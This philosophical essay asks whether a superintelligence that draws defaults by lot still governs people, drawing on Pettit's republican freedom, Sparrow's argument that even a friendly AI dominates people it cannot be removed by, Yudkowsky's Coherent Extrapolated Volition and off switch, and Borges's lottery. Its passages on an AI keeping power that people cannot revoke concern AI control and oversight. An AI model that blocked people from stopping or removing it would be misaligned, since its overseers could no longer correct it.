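A superintelligence that draws defaults at random does more than allow the bad results, though a defender of the draw might say that chance causes them. If the draw gives a woman a health plan that doesn't cover her medicine and the superintelligence's systems enrol her, it has put her in that plan. This matters because many philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. They think, for example, that it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull him out. The superintelligence would have a better claim to be merely allowing the harm if it left alone a default that somebody else had set.

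Even then, the claim might not excuse much. James Rachels, in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), describes two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks the second man is no better than the first. Critics can reply that both men wanted the boy dead, whereas a benevolent ruler wants nobody to lose. Still, the second man could easily have saved the boy, and allowing a harm is hardest to excuse when preventing it is that easy. A superintelligence could usually prevent a bad default just as easily. Its only excuse would be that preventing it meant steering people, so it would have to show that not steering them was worth the harm.

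Another defence is that the superintelligence foresees the losses but does not intend them. Suppose it draws separately for 1,000 people, at even odds, between a good plan and a bad one. If by luck everyone got the good plan, a benevolent superintelligence would be glad, so it does not intend that anyone should lose. But it does intend to expose each person to the risk, since the draw requires it. It also knows that about 500 people will lose, as the chance that everyone gets the good plan is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Not knowing who will lose is a poor excuse, just as a factory owner could not excuse a fatal leak by saying he didn't know which neighbours it would kill.

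The traditional doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from foreseen harm, excuses a foreseen harm only if the good is important enough to justify it. Most versions also require that there be no less harmful way to achieve that good. The draw between the two plans fails this second condition, because a draw among only good plans, like the one suggested for Medicare, would keep the ruler's preferences out equally well and spare the 500 people. The superintelligence is therefore responsible for including the bad plan, even if it isn't responsible for which people got it.

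This reply is weaker when people disagree about which options are bad. If a superintelligence removed every option it thought harmful from a list of ways to teach religion before drawing one at random, it would decide much of what the draw was supposed to leave open. It could defend removing options that nobody would accept. For any other option, it has to choose between steering people and letting some of them end up worse off by a standard that others reject.

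### The power to stop the lottery

A superintelligence that never interfered with a lottery over defaults might still have the power to do so. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends the republican view of freedom, on which an agent dominates a person if it can interfere at will in her basic choices, even if it never does. One of his examples is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks only with his permission. Similarly, if a superintelligence could cancel the lottery whenever it liked, people would keep their randomly drawn defaults only with its permission. It probably could cancel the lottery, since people who delegate a decision usually keep the power to take it back, as Sunstein (2023) observes in *Second-Order Decisions*.

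Setting a default may not itself be interference in Pettit's sense. He defines interference as removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. Setting a default that anyone can change with a word does none of this, and Pettit adds that people may not need protection against trivial penalties. But making switching impossible or describing the alternatives misleadingly would be interference, and a superintelligence that picks the default at random could still do both.

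Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's earlier work to a benevolent superintelligence. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he writes. He argues that even an AI that consulted people and carried out their decisions would dominate them if they could not remove it from power, as citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough for Sparrow, because it would still be able to. The AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

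Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same argument would give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in our choices, and we could not remove him. Anyone who would welcome such a God therefore has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. The reply shows how demanding the republican standard is, though it will not trouble people who would rather not have a divine ruler.

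Suppose the superintelligence builds a lottery that it cannot stop. On Pettit's account this is an improvement, because an agent dominates you only if it has power over you now, not if it might gain that power later. If the superintelligence really had lost its power over the lottery, people would only have to worry about how likely it was to regain it. But Luck quotes a stricter definition, on which power is arbitrary unless reliable rules give the people subject to it control over its use. An unstoppable lottery limits the superintelligence without giving anyone else control, and nobody could correct it if the list turned out to include a terrible option. It would be better if people, but not the superintelligence, could stop the lottery.

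The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to inferiority rather than domination. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, someone with less power than you is your inferior only if you use or endorse your power, or she submits to it. A ruler could therefore stop treating people as inferiors by refusing to use or endorse its power, and drawing lots might be part of that refusal. But Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can stand in such relations, so his theory may not apply to an AI.

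### When people ask for the draw

The argument that randomizing is not governing is strongest when the people affected choose to randomize. If two friends agree to toss a coin for the last concert ticket, the loser cannot complain that anyone imposed the result on her. Similarly, a population could vote to have certain defaults drawn by lot, and the superintelligence would then be carrying out their decision. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say lotteries for jury service appeal partly because any judgement about who should serve would be contentious, and voters might want a lottery for defaults for the same reason.

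A randomized default applies to people who have not chosen, so their choice cannot justify it. Someone who tells the superintelligence "toss a coin for me" has made an active choice, so she is not subject to the default. People's agreement to the default has to come from a general vote or from an instruction they gave earlier.

Agreement can also go out of date. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, prefers to base a state's legitimacy on people's control over it. By that standard, one vote for a lottery would not be enough, and people would also have to be able to change the list or abolish the draw later. If they could, the superintelligence would be more like a clerk running the lottery for them than a ruler.

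### Leaving the future to people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, addressed a similar problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and leave options open where humanity's course was still unpredictable. He hoped people would end up living under a few background rules they could understand, with nobody managing the details of their lives.

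He did not think this would free the programmers from deciding. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", he wrote, because they would have to define what it means for humanity to want something, and different definitions might lead to different futures. He thought they could have an off switch to stop the AI before it was finally set going, but not a steering wheel to choose what it did.

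Yudkowsky would roll dice to choose an AI program's random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers it needs. Although small differences between seeds could have large effects later, nobody could know which seed would favour whom, so there would be little point in fighting over them. But when people's wishes are too uncertain to extrapolate, he thinks a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. That rule seems to forbid tossing a coin to set a default on which people's wishes conflict, although some default has to apply in the meantime.

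He also suggested a way to measure how much the programmers decide. If the first attempt to define humanity's wishes failed, he would let them try others, up to about three in all. He counted this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so choosing among n options takes log₂ n bits, and log₂ 3 is about 1.6.

The same measure can show how much of the selection of a default is made by a ruler and how much by a random draw. Suppose there are 1,024 possible defaults, so selecting one takes 10 bits. If the superintelligence picks a shortlist of eight and then draws from it, the shortlist accounts for 7 bits and the draw for 3. The superintelligence has done most of the selecting, although it did not choose the winner. Because the measure counts every option equally, it overstates the superintelligence's influence if nearly all the excluded options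 were ones nobody would want.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on the long-term future, argues that forces nobody chose, such as markets and arms races, still largely shape history, but that deliberate choice will probably take over at some point, perhaps with the help of AI. Preventing this would itself take some deliberate steering. Similarly, a superintelligence that used random numbers to imitate an unplanned world would still be planning how much to leave unplanned. The essay adds that no single agent has to do the steering, and that a well-informed liberal democracy could. If the worry is that one agent decides too much, dividing the decisions among many people may help more than randomizing them.

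*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a forum post, suggests that a superintelligence doesn't need to randomize to respect people's decisions. It argues that a decision can still be yours if a superintelligence foresees it or carries it out for you, just as it can be yours even though your body follows the laws of physics, as long as it comes from your own thinking, without influences that turn you into someone else. Too much help would make it less yours. On this view, a default that matches what you would have decided respects your agency more than a coin toss, which takes no account of your thinking.

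But the post also stresses that a person's decisions depend on what happens to her, so she could decide differently in different lives. It proposes considering all the possible lives in which nobody manipulates her, and letting her decisions in those lives largely settle how to combine them. If her decisions about that also differ from life to life, someone else has to choose a method.

### A menu of procedures is also a menu

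A superintelligence could set a default by lot, by vote or by its own judgement. If choosing among these procedures is a way of governing, it could draw lots for the procedure too, but it would still have to decide which procedures to include in the draw. Any ruler who tries to avoid deciding how to decide has the same problem.

Adding a draw at a higher level can also change the odds. Suppose there are three options, X, Y and Z. Most people favour X, and the superintelligence favours Y. A simple draw gives each option a one-in-three chance. Now suppose the superintelligence first draws lots to choose between a simple draw, a majority vote and its own judgement. Z can win only through the simple draw, so its chance is ⅓ × ⅓, or 11 percent. X and Y each have a chance of ⅓ + 1/9, or 44 percent. By adding a draw, the superintelligence has raised its favourite's chance from 33 to 44 percent.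 It could also draw lots to choose the list of procedures, but someone would have to write the candidate lists.

The regress can stop when the next choice makes no difference. If a coin and a die both give even odds, nobody needs to draw lots to choose between them. But this settles only which device to use, because the list of options and their odds do affect the result.

Human beings also have practical reasons to stop deliberating about how to decide. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that people seldom deliberate fully about which strategy to use, because this could take as much effort as the original decision. Usually some feature of the situation suggests one. We don't blame someone who tosses a coin over where to have lunch for not comparing every other method. A superintelligence could compare them all quickly, so it could not claim that it had to stop where it did.

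A procedure might also be justified if using it to choose a procedure would select the same one. Yudkowsky hoped for a process of this kind, in which people could say how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, use that definition to answer the question again, and continue until the answer stopped changing. However, he accepted that there might be several stable answers.

Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 citizens want majority rule, and the other 40 want every change to require unanimous agreement. If the town starts with majority rule, it votes 60 to 40 to keep it. If it starts with the unanimity rule, the 40 can block any change. Either rule stays in force once chosen, so whoever picks the first rule also settles the later one. A lottery is less likely to stay in force, because a fair draw between lotteries and votes picks votes half the time.

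The most promising place to stop is with the people affected. If everyone accepts a procedure, nobody is left to demand a reason for it. Full agreement is unlikely, but being able to reopen the decision later would give people some of the same protection. The superintelligence would still make the first choice, but the public could then change the odds, the list or the procedure. Yudkowsky similarly prefers to start with a procedure for humanity as a whole, because he thinks people could use it to move to a system based on each individual's wishes but could not move in the other direction. Starting with a choice that people can undo helps only if the superintelligence can't prevent them from undoing it.

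### Rule wholly by lot

In his story *The Lottery in Babylon* (1941), Jorge Luis Borges imagines a society that leaves everything to chance. The lottery begins with ordinary tickets and prizes. Its organizers add fines to make it more exciting, and then prison terms for people who don't pay them. Eventually the lottery becomes secret, costs nothing to enter, and is compulsory for all free men, and the Company that runs it takes over all public power. A draw can make a man a high official or have him killed. The Babylonians then use chance to decide how each result is carried out, so every decision leads to more draws and none is final. After a death sentence, for example, further draws decide who will execute the man, or whether he will receive a treasure instead.

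Borges's Babylon follows the regress as far as it will go, yet the lottery still seems to have an organizer, the Company. Some Babylonians say that the Company disappeared centuries ago, some that it is all-powerful but influences only tiny things such as the cry of a bird, and others that it has never existed. Nobody can find out which account is true, because any event might be the result of a secret draw.

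On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate people, and a die is not an agent. The Company therefore dominates the Babylonians if it exists, and they are merely unlucky if it doesn't. Either way, they live the same lives and cannot plan for next year, so removing the ruler's will from a decision is not enough to let people run their own lives. Randomized defaults are much less frightening than Babylon's draws because people can switch away from them, as long as they know that there was a draw and what it gave them.

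In *Justice by Lottery*, the political theorist Goodwin (1992) discusses Borges's fable and imagines a more attractive society, Aleatoria, in which lots distribute most goods, even the right to have children. She argues that in many areas, including political power, regular, random reallocation would be fairer and more democratic than the methods liberal democracies use. She proposes this to make people more equal, not to avoid governing.

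Such a society would have to decide many things that it could not settle by lot, including which goods to put in the lottery and how often to redistribute them. Suppose one person in ten can hold a desirable kind of job, and the society draws lots for these jobs every five years. Over 50 years, a person has a 35 percent chance of never getting one (0.9¹⁰). If people took turns instead, which Goodwin also considers, everyone would get exactly one term. Whoever chose between the two methods would decide whether about a third of the population never got such a job.

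Drawing lots for political power offers a way to limit the power of whoever runs the lottery, such as the Company in Borges's "The Lottery in Babylon". If the people who run it also get their posts by lot and have to give them up at the next draw, none of them controls it for long. A superintelligence that ran the lottery would not have to leave at the next draw, so people would need some other way to remove it.
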